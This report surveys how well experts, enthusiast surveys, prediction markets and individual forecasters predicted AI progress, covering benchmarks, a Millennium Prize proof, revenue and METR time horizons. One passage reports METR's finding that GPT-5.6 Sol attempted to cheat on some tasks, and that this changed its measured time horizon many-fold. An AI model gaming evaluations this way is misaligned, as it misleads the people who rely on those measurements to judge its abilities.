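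Benchmark surprises have only slightly changed the panel's long-range views. In its first survey and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Mathematics was the largest miss

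AI researchers expected mathematics to be one of the last things AI mastered. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of proving top-level theorems within 50 years, the longest wait for any task on the list. In 2023 the two longest waits were again for mathematics, and both were longer than the wait for AI to install the wiring in a new house. Grace and colleagues report 22 years for proving theorems that a top journal would publish and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

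In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven famous mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered a prize for solving each. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a problem of that standing in about 2054.

LEAP's panelists answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

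The first two numbers are close to a forecast that ignores AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another being solved was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. One past solution is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but the similarity suggests that the median expert expected AI to make little difference before the 2030s.

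A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of these problems, as Todd notes, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

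The Riemann proof came about 28 years before the AI researchers' median date. The survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a lab could do it within a year, so solving a problem of this standing probably counted as feasible by late 2025. About a year earlier, the researchers had given even odds of it becoming feasible within three decades.

A median date leaves half the probability for earlier years, so it doesn't show how surprised researchers should be when an event comes early. The 2016 respondents put the 50% date for top-level theorems in 2066 and the 10% date in 2026. Their forecast allowed for rapid progress, which the 50% date alone doesn't show. Still, a well-calibrated group should rarely see an event arrive within two years when it expected to wait thirty. Differences in wording can double the forecast wait, as they did between the two versions of the 2023 question,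 but they can't account for a miss this large.

The pessimists on the LEAP panel overestimated how hard it would be for AI to solve a Millennium problem. One mathematician wrote that gifted students can solve Olympiad questions in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can consume a career. Others said that solving one would take concepts that current AI could not invent, and perhaps a new kind of system. They trusted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one. A competitor solved one 20 months after he said this, so his forecast was much closer than the president's.

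A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. If the Forecasting Research Institute resolves the 2030 question to "yes", an expert who said 50% will have a Brier penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.64 for the median expert, who said 20%, and at least 0.81 for the most skeptical quarter.

Many skeptical panelists thought 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before making an award. If the question's resolution depends on the award, they could be right about 2027 even though AI has already solved the problem. A delay of a few years would hardly matter by 2040, so it doesn't explain why a quarter of the experts still put the chance at 30% or less for that year.

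## Open surveys of people who follow AI closely

Anyone who finds an open survey can answer it, whereas AI Impacts and LEAP choose whom to invite. Most respondents to open surveys already read about AI. AI Digest's survey about 2025 is the most direct test of how well these enthusiasts forecast a year ahead.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote the survey for *AI 2025 Forecasts* when many people were asking whether AI progress had hit a wall. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and all the forecasts were for the end of 2025. After filtering, there were 421 respondents. Every question was optional, and 317 to 380 people answered each numerical one. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, so some respondents had probably seen them before answering.

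Most respondents were early in their careers, and 90% of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. Epoch AI describes them as probably more optimistic about the speed of near-term progress than almost anyone else. If enthusiasts generally overestimate progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

### Five benchmarks

Three of the starting scores changed after OpenAI announced o3, partway through the survey.

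| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Updated after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. On the four that use percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points if based on the opening scores and by 30 if based on the updated scores.

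Respondents correctly expected a large improvement on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems. The best AI started slightly below the median human expert, who scores 0.66 in eight hours. The forecast of 1.1 put it close to the 90th-percentile expert, who scores 1.22. People who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would train their models for this kind of work and that the tasks give quick feedback. Those with forecasts in the middle of the range relied more on past rates of improvement. Some respondents forecast more than the estimated maximum of 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

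People disagreed more about OSWorld, the test of computer use. Optimists thought companies could solve its tasks with more engineering effort. Pessimists thought the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models did poorly. Epoch AI considers that objection overstated because an AI can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though probably few people knew this at the time.

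Past scores on OSWorld gave little guidance. The best score had doubled from about 12% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the time the survey opened. It would have reached about 46% at the end of 2025 if it had kept rising by the same number of points each month, or about 80% if it had kept doubling at the same rate. The median forecast and the outcome both fell between those figures.

### Too low on hacking, too high on programming

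Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in software and exploit them. The fastest human teams took from two minutes to almost 25 hours per task. The median forecast was too low by 20 percentage points, equivalent to eight tasks.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. According to Epoch AI, some stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Many others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that did well at hacking competitions would look dangerous and invite scrutiny. These respondents were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, and they overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high scores.

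The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score. It listed the best result as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Respondents argued that its tasks suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also noted that companies were tuning their models for this benchmark, which Anthropic often put first when announcing a model. Others pointed out that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising, and expected this one to keep climbing until the benchmark was nearly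 saturated.

Epoch AI finds all of these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. The benchmark's faulty problems are probably too few to explain the gap. In Epoch AI's own tests, many models together have solved 87% of the problems at least once. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single system would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

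Part of the error may have come from o3's score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues explain that OpenAI counted the best of the model's five attempts at each problem, while the survey allowed only one. Under the survey's rules, the best score in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started from 71.7% started almost 10 points too high, which is more than the median forecast's final error. Some respondents started too low, from the old 55%, because the organizers took several weeks to update the figure.

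Professional forecasters of AI made a similar error. The AI Futures Project, which helped write the survey, also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called actual progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

### How o3 changed the answers

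OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. People who answered after the announcement generally gave higher forecasts than those who answered before it, and the difference was largest on FrontierMath.

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7% because the organizers pooled two groups of answers whose errors happened to cancel out. Epoch AI puts the median before the announcement about 30 points below the final result, or around 10%. AI passed that level within weeks, a year ahead of the deadline. The median after the announcement was about 10 points too high, or around 50%.

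If OpenAI had waited until February, the survey's FrontierMath forecast would have been about 10%, a worse miss than the one on Cybench. People would now cite that miss as proof that even enthusiasts can't keep up with AI. The accuracy of the pooled forecast therefore depended heavily on when the survey opened and closed.

Who ran the tests partly explains the later group's overshoot. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of o3 was about 18.7%. Starting 5 points too high could account for half of the 10-point error. The rest looks like an overreaction to one impressive result. The analyst who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and admits to the same mistake.

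The comparison is imperfect because different people answered before and after the announcement, and those who fill in a survey in its first three weeks may differ from those who wait for the deadline. But the gap on FrontierMath, about 40 points, is probably too large to be explained by that difference.

### Fast and slow timelines, same accuracy

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

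The AI Futures Project noted that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, and suggested that this would "naively" put AI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI by then and those who didn't were equally accurate on benchmarks, which is a good reason not to draw that conclusion. If accurate benchmark forecasts were evidence for 2030, the first group should have been more accurate. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how far high scores are from machines that can do every job.

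### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without people. Both ratings had risen by April 2025. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and the organizers eventually also resolved that question to "yes".

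These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what you would get by answering 50% each time. But the score depends heavily on the weapons question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void that question because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the category. Without it, the score would improve to 0.14.

Respondents' explanations suggest a real misjudgment about weapons. Many argued, apparently correctly, that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. However, OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered a model that could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. Respondents didn't expect that, but GPT-5.2 appears to have reached this level by the end of the year.

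Respondents underestimated revenue most. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had again given them an outdated starting figure, $4.7 billion, when the correct one for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so their forecast would have been too low even with current data.

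The enthusiasts made the opposite error about public opinion. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.45% named computers or advancing technology. The enthusiasts expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the result was 0.625%. They missed by almost 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by less than 0.2. Those who forecast more than 5% expected the public to become alarmed about job losses and AI safety. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number.

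### Were their ranges wide enough?

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast.

| Question | Intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

About 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome, which suggests slight overconfidence. If the intervals were independent, chance would rarely move that share more than 3 points from the expected 80%, so 77% would be borderline evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

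All 149 people who gave an interval for RE-Bench were predicting the same number, so their answers were not independent. If the best system had scored 1.6 instead of 1.13, many of them would have been wrong. The survey therefore tested the group on only seven outcomes. Treating the seven questions as the sample gives the same average, 77%, but a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 87%, so the respondents could have been clearly overconfident, well calibrated or a little too cautious.

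The seven questions provide fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence, because benchmark scores tend to rise together and respondents who gave a high forecast on one question tended to give high forecasts on others. The revenue question alone also makes the difference between a good result and a slightly disappointing one. Without it, coverage is 80%, and on the five benchmarks alone it is 81%.

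The 85.8% figure used for OSWorld may date from before Epoch AI revised the outcome upward. If so, the true coverage is probably lower, because the revised outcome is further from the median forecast.

Only 35 to 39% of the people who answered each question gave an interval. They may have been more careful than the rest, or more used to thinking in probabilities. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether people who gave only a single number had a realistic idea of how wrong they might be.

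### Carlini's readers

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in AI security, ran a similar survey on his website and found much worse overconfidence before any outcomes were known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. He posted about 30 questions five days before AI Digest opened its survey. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. The questions concerned 2027 and 2030, so readers were forecasting about two years ahead or more.

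When Carlini (2025) published readers' answers in February, he highlighted a question about programming contests. Readers had given 90% ranges for the share of human contestants that the best AI would beat. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them will be wrong whatever the result.

For example, suppose 50 people say AI will beat between 20 and 40% of contestants, and another 50 say between 60 and 80%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one group must be wrong, and coverage can't exceed 50%.

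One such question wouldn't prove that people are badly calibrated in general, because even well-calibrated people sometimes miss together. But to average 90% coverage, they would need four questions with 100% coverage for every one with 50%. Carlini says that people were consistently overconfident across all his questions, which would make that impossible, although he gives the limit of one half only for the programming question.

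Some individual answers support Carlini. At least a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, a very narrow range for a fast-growing industry. Others gave ranges for the programming question that ended below 50%, although he thought o1 could probably already beat half the contestants in some competitions. These readers were probably wrong about what models could already do, so their error came as much from outdated knowledge as from overconfidence about the future.

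AI Digest's respondents did far better, with 58 to 87% of their 80% intervals containing the outcome. Their task was easier because they were forecasting only one year ahead and the survey gave them current scores and pages of background. They could also skip the interval, while half of Carlini's questions required one. The two surveys therefore can't show whether AI Digest attracted better forecasters or just made forecasting easier.

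Carlini promised to email respondents each January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how their predictions were holding up. He said he might begin resolving the clearest questions in 2026, but he doesn't appear to have published any grades yet.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion again, along with "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work. Respondents also forecast how quickly METR's time horizon will double during the year.

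To resolve that question, the organizers will take the models that set a new record over twelve months, fit a line to the logarithm of their time horizons and convert its slope into a doubling time. Fitting a line makes the result less sensitive to one noisy measurement than taking the year's highest time horizon would. But two people who expect the same time horizon in December can rightly give different answers if they expect the gains to come at different times.

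The market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, copies the survey's question. In early March, traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and an 18% chance to one under three months. Doubling every three months would raise the January time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to about 85 hours in a year. The survey's respondents may have answered differently from these traders.

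Doubling times confused some traders. One calculated that growth from about 5 hours to 19 would be nearly two doublings in a year, and wondered whether that meant a doubling time of less than three months. Another explained that it meant about six months. Some survey respondents may have made the same mistake, which would make their answers look much more optimistic than their real expectations.

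In early December 2026 the outcome looked close to what the traders had expected. The best models' time horizon had grown from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 40 hours, a working week, in around a year. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. The fitted line could give a somewhat different number, and the new tasks METR introduced in November complicate the comparison. The rules allow an updated task set only if it is a clear successor, with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project will have to decide whether the new tasks qualify.

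Enthusiasts who forecast benchmark scores for 2026 had to allow for another year of large gains. By mid-June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers would reach 80% by the end of the year. By September, the best score was 94%. Adding 2025's gain of about 39 points to the score at the start of 2026 would have produced a forecast of 79%, which was at least 15 points too low.

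## Crowd platforms and prediction markets

People who answered AI Digest's survey made their forecasts once, a year ahead. On crowd platforms and prediction markets, forecasters can revise their predictions whenever there is news, which updates the combined forecast. On 16 December 2025, traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a 15% chance that a model released by the end of August would reach a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR then published results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and by 7 February 2026 traders had raised that chance to 21% and lowered the chance of a time horizon under 8 hours from 44% to 12%.

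Participants also choose which questions to answer, and they build a record over time. These sites can use that record to give more weight to people who have been right before, whereas AI Digest's survey counted everyone's answer equally.

### From many forecasts to one probability

Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts. The community prediction is the median of everyone's current forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. According to Metaculus, the "Metaculus Prediction" also gives more weight to people with good records and then pushes the result away from 50%, a step called extremizing. If several people with different information each say 70%, their combined information may justify 80%, but their median stays at 70%.

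According to Metaculus, even the simple median forecast would have ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

On Manifold, people trade shares using a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.71 mana corresponds to a probability of 71%. Someone who believes the chance is 85% expects to gain 0.14 mana on each share bought at that price. Such purchases raise the price until nobody thinks "yes" is underpriced.

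If no other person takes the opposite side of a trade, the site's software does. In a simplified version of the rule, the software holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. With 100 of each, the probability is 50%, and someone who spends 50 mana on "yes" raises it to 69%. With 1,000 of each, the same purchase raises it only to 52%. The price in a small market can therefore reflect one person's trades.

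Forecasting on Metaculus is free, and nobody can gain influence over the median by being more confident. On Manifold, a bet of 1,000 mana moves the price more than a bet of 10. Traders who have been right have more mana to bet, so they can influence the price more, but they may have earned that mana on elections or football rather than AI.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

The most detailed accuracy figures for AI questions date from 2023, when Metaculus scored its forecasts on all 152 questions that had resolved, of which 64 were yes-or-no and 88 were numerical. For the numerical questions, it used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the value be at most 10? at most 11?") and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score.

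| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community did better on numerical questions, where its score was 44% below the baseline, than on yes-or-no questions, where it was 17% below. But the numerical baseline is easy to beat because it spreads probability evenly over the whole range that the question allows. If the best system already scores 50% on a benchmark, the baseline still assigns the same probability to a record of 5% as to one of 60%.

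The yes-or-no baseline, always saying 50%, is also easy to beat. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to "no". If the AI questions followed that pattern, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community's 0.207. Metaculus objected to critics who called the community's score "near chance". In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good defense of the crowd's calibration, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were informative.

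These scores also average over the whole time each question was open, so they include forecasts made shortly before the outcome. Only 13 yes-or-no AI questions had forecasts from a full year before they resolved. The community's forecasts at that point scored 0.254, no better than forecasting 50% every time, while the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few to conclude much from either score alone, but the gap suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whose forecasts are counted.

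Extremizing forecasts and giving more weight to good forecasters did not help on numerical questions. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and extremizing increased that overconfidence.

### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a prize-money tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, measures of computing power, counts of new research papers, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years.

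Prieto recorded the percentile at which each outcome fell in the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when the question closed. Across all the questions, the outcomes were spread about evenly over the percentiles, as they would be for an unbiased forecaster. However, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors canceled out. Their forecasts on the economic questions were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

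Prieto suggests that AI may improve quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but doubts that the other questions measured AI progress very well. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that AI uses. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. The worst misses on computing power came from a spike in chip prices, probably due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

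The benchmark finding is more solid and agrees with the contests of 2021 and 2022, but it isn't fully independent of them because many of the questions resolved during the same period of rapid improvement in language models. An earlier analysis from July 2021, covering 64 Metaculus AI questions, found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

Prieto graded accuracy with a logarithmic score that compares each forecast with an even spread over the possible range. A score of zero matches the even spread, and each additional point means the forecast put twice as much probability around the true value. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, or about 1.6 times as much probability as the even spread, and about 30% of them did worse than the even spread. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. Part of the gap arose because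 many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus.

In an earlier series of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions and 0.25 on 23 yes-or-no questions. These averages aren't comparable, because a yes-or-no forecast can score at most 1 point, while a narrow and correct numerical forecast can score several. A forecaster who gave a 59% chance to the actual outcome of every yes-or-no question would average 0.25.

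Forecasts for less than a year ahead were not clearly more accurate than forecasts for about two years ahead. Equal accuracy would be surprising, and the data can't rule out a large difference. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of the horizon extends to a loss of 0.002 points, presumably per day. Over a year, that would add up to 0.73 points, more than the tournament's average score.

When forecasters were too optimistic, it was usually by a wide margin. The outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, although a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should fall in the higher range four times as often. Prieto found no last-minute breakthroughs like the one that changed the result of Steinhardt's MATH question, so bad timing doesn't explain the largest misses.

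### Betting on METR's time horizon

In late 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes. The staff members who doubted that they could still measure it a year later also forecast how long it would be if they could. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would exceed 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. These answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours, or a doubling about every four and a half months. One reader called that far above the trend.

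Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* was a market on the same quantity. The table compares the traders' probabilities on 1 February 2026 with the poll and Cotra's forecast.

| 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | METR staff | Cotra | Manifold traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 hours | 68% | just under 80% | 71% |
| Above 24 hours | – | 50% | 34% |
| Above 32 hours | 29% | about a third | 23% |
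| Above 40 hours | – | about 20% | 14% |

The traders and the staff nearly agreed, but their forecasts were not independent, because someone had posted the poll's results under the market. Cotra expected more progress than either group.

If the questions resolve at about 40 hours, the best models' level in early December 2026, the staff's Brier scores (lower is better) will be 0.10 for the 16-hour threshold and 0.50 for the 32-hour threshold, and the traders' will be 0.08 and 0.59. Both groups correctly expected fast growth but underestimated it. Because both thresholds apply to the same number, the two results count as only one test of each group's forecasting.

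A market with a much shorter horizon was also too low. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, 67 people traded on the longest time horizon METR would report for models released by the end of that month. Before METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, they gave a 57% chance that it would be between 6 and 8 hours and a 13% chance that it would be between 8 and 16. One trader called the 6-to-8-hour range "the obvious bet" given the trend. METR's estimate was about 12 hours. An even split across the market's six ranges would have given the correct one 17%. But METR's estimate was so noisy that the traders' forecast may have been closer to the true time horizon than to the published figure.

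Traders also had to guess what METR would be able to publish. Under the August market's rules, the question is cancelled and everyone's stake is returned if later results can't be compared with those of mid-2025. Fast progress made cancellation more likely, so the traders' prices, like the staff's answers, were probably lower than what people really expected.

METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures (its standard practice), 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate passes every threshold from 12 hours up on Manifold's 2026 market, all of which the 11.3-hour estimate misses.

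### Small crowds

Thirty people had traded in the 2026 market by February, and having more traders may not make it more accurate. The number of forecasters made no difference to accuracy in the AI Progress Tournament, where questions attracted between 25 and 100 people. Prieto also quotes Manifold as saying that calibration improves little beyond about 15 traders.

The number of traders can be misleading when one person bets far more than the others. Somebody in the 2026 market offered to buy 10,000 mana of "yes" shares at 59%, more than the roughly 9,000 mana traded in total. The price can't fall below 59% until the bidder withdraws the offer or other people sell enough to fill it. Few new users could do that, because they start with 1,000 mana.

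Some AI markets have almost no traders. Manifold's *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon* had four, and the probability on each of its ten ranges was between 5% and 23%. Those probabilities mostly reflect where the market started rather than what traders forecast.

AI systems could fill in for missing forecasters, and they are now about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Each question's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question, equivalent to giving the outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. Metaculus found a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 0.26, a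 statistical tie. The questions ranged from gasoline prices to elections and resolved within months, so they don't show how well bots forecast AI a year ahead.

### Choosing the questions

Forecasters on these sites choose which questions to answer, so their average scores depend partly on those choices. Metaculus corrects for this with a "peer score", which compares each forecaster only with others on the same question. Forecasters therefore earn little from easy questions, because everyone else gets them right too.

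There is no such correction for the choice of questions. Metaculus's AI category includes questions about export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warns that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. There is less evidence on capability questions alone. Metaculus shared first place with Steinhardt in his ranking, but that result was based on two benchmarks.

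### Inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies and some outside testers know how unreleased models perform. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and received further information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be long. During that gap, METR's staff may know the answer to a question that others are still betting on.

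Some real-money markets forbid insiders to trade. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* bars anyone with "material, non-public information", as well as employees of the organization that verifies the outcome. The rules name OpenAI as that organization, apparently by mistake, so the second ban covers OpenAI's employees and not Anthropic's.

Insider trading helps readers who only want an accurate probability, because insiders' bets move the price toward the truth. But the other traders would lose to people they can't compete with, and many would eventually leave. The METR poll suggests that inside knowledge helps less with forecasts a year ahead, since the staff's forecasts barely differed from the traders'. Most of the models that will set next year's records don't exist yet, so insiders have the largest advantage in the last few months before a question closes.

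## Individual forecasters who graded their own numbers

A few people who forecast under their own names have publicly gone back over what they wrote to look for their mistakes. It is harder to say why a crowd forecast was wrong, because no single person did the reasoning. Individual forecasters make few forecasts and judge the outcomes themselves, so their scores are weaker evidence than a large survey's, but they usually explain how they arrived at each number.

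### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Miles Brundage, who studies how AI affects society, published a list of forecasts for the end of the year, each with a probability. Many were about video games, which researchers at the time used to test whether one learning method could master many tasks. A year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) judged whether eleven of the forecasts had come true. On the scale he used for game scores, 100% equals the score of a professional game tester.

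| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median score across Atari games is 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Same score is 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean score across Atari games is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| AI matches a 2016 system on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| AI scores over 120% on DeepMind's Labyrinth games | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
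| No human beats the Go program AlphaGo in a match | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| AI scores over 120% on the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| "Really impressive" result in transfer learning | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Deep learning bot in the top three of a StarCraft contest | 60% | No | 0.36 |

Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22. It should have been 0.21, because his calculation included a penalty for a twelfth forecast that he had excluded. His probabilities implied that seven or eight of the eleven forecasts he counted would come true, and seven did, so he wasn't noticeably overconfident. But he described two of the forecasts, on human-level AI and AlphaGo, as freebies. Without them his score would be 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

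He did best where he could extend a trend. For the Atari scores, he had plotted past results and continued the lines by eye. For speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, he had relied on a few optimistic experts. He had expected a breakthrough in transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another) mainly because so many researchers were working on it. He later realized that researchers often choose a problem because it is hard.

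Brundage asked outside specialists about the unclear cases. One of them, the Atari researcher Marc Bellemare, thought that all three Atari score forecasts would have failed if systems had been compared at equal computing power. The system that settled both forecasts of the median score, with 434%, had used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best result Brundage knew of with resources like those of 2016 was 223%. If all three forecasts had failed, his Brier score would have been 0.30. He hadn't set any limit on computing power, so he was right to count the forecasts as true, but they were partly forecasts of how much labs would spend on computing.

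All four of Brundage's incorrect forecasts were too optimistic. He warned against reading too much into this, because several of his forecasts had no upper limit. If AI had scored 1,000% on Labyrinth, his forecast of "over 120%" would still have counted as correct, although he would have greatly underestimated progress.

### Half credit in the State of AI Report

The highest-placed deep learning bot in the StarCraft contest came fourth, and Brundage counted his forecast as false. The yearly State of AI Report would probably have graded it a "partial", worth half a point, which it gives to predictions that were "directionally right but failed a specific condition".

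By July 2026 they had graded 59 predictions as 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The 2026 edition added ten more, made in 2025, with two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate for those ten was 20% counting only full hits and 45% counting each partial as half a hit, the widest gap between the two rates in any year.

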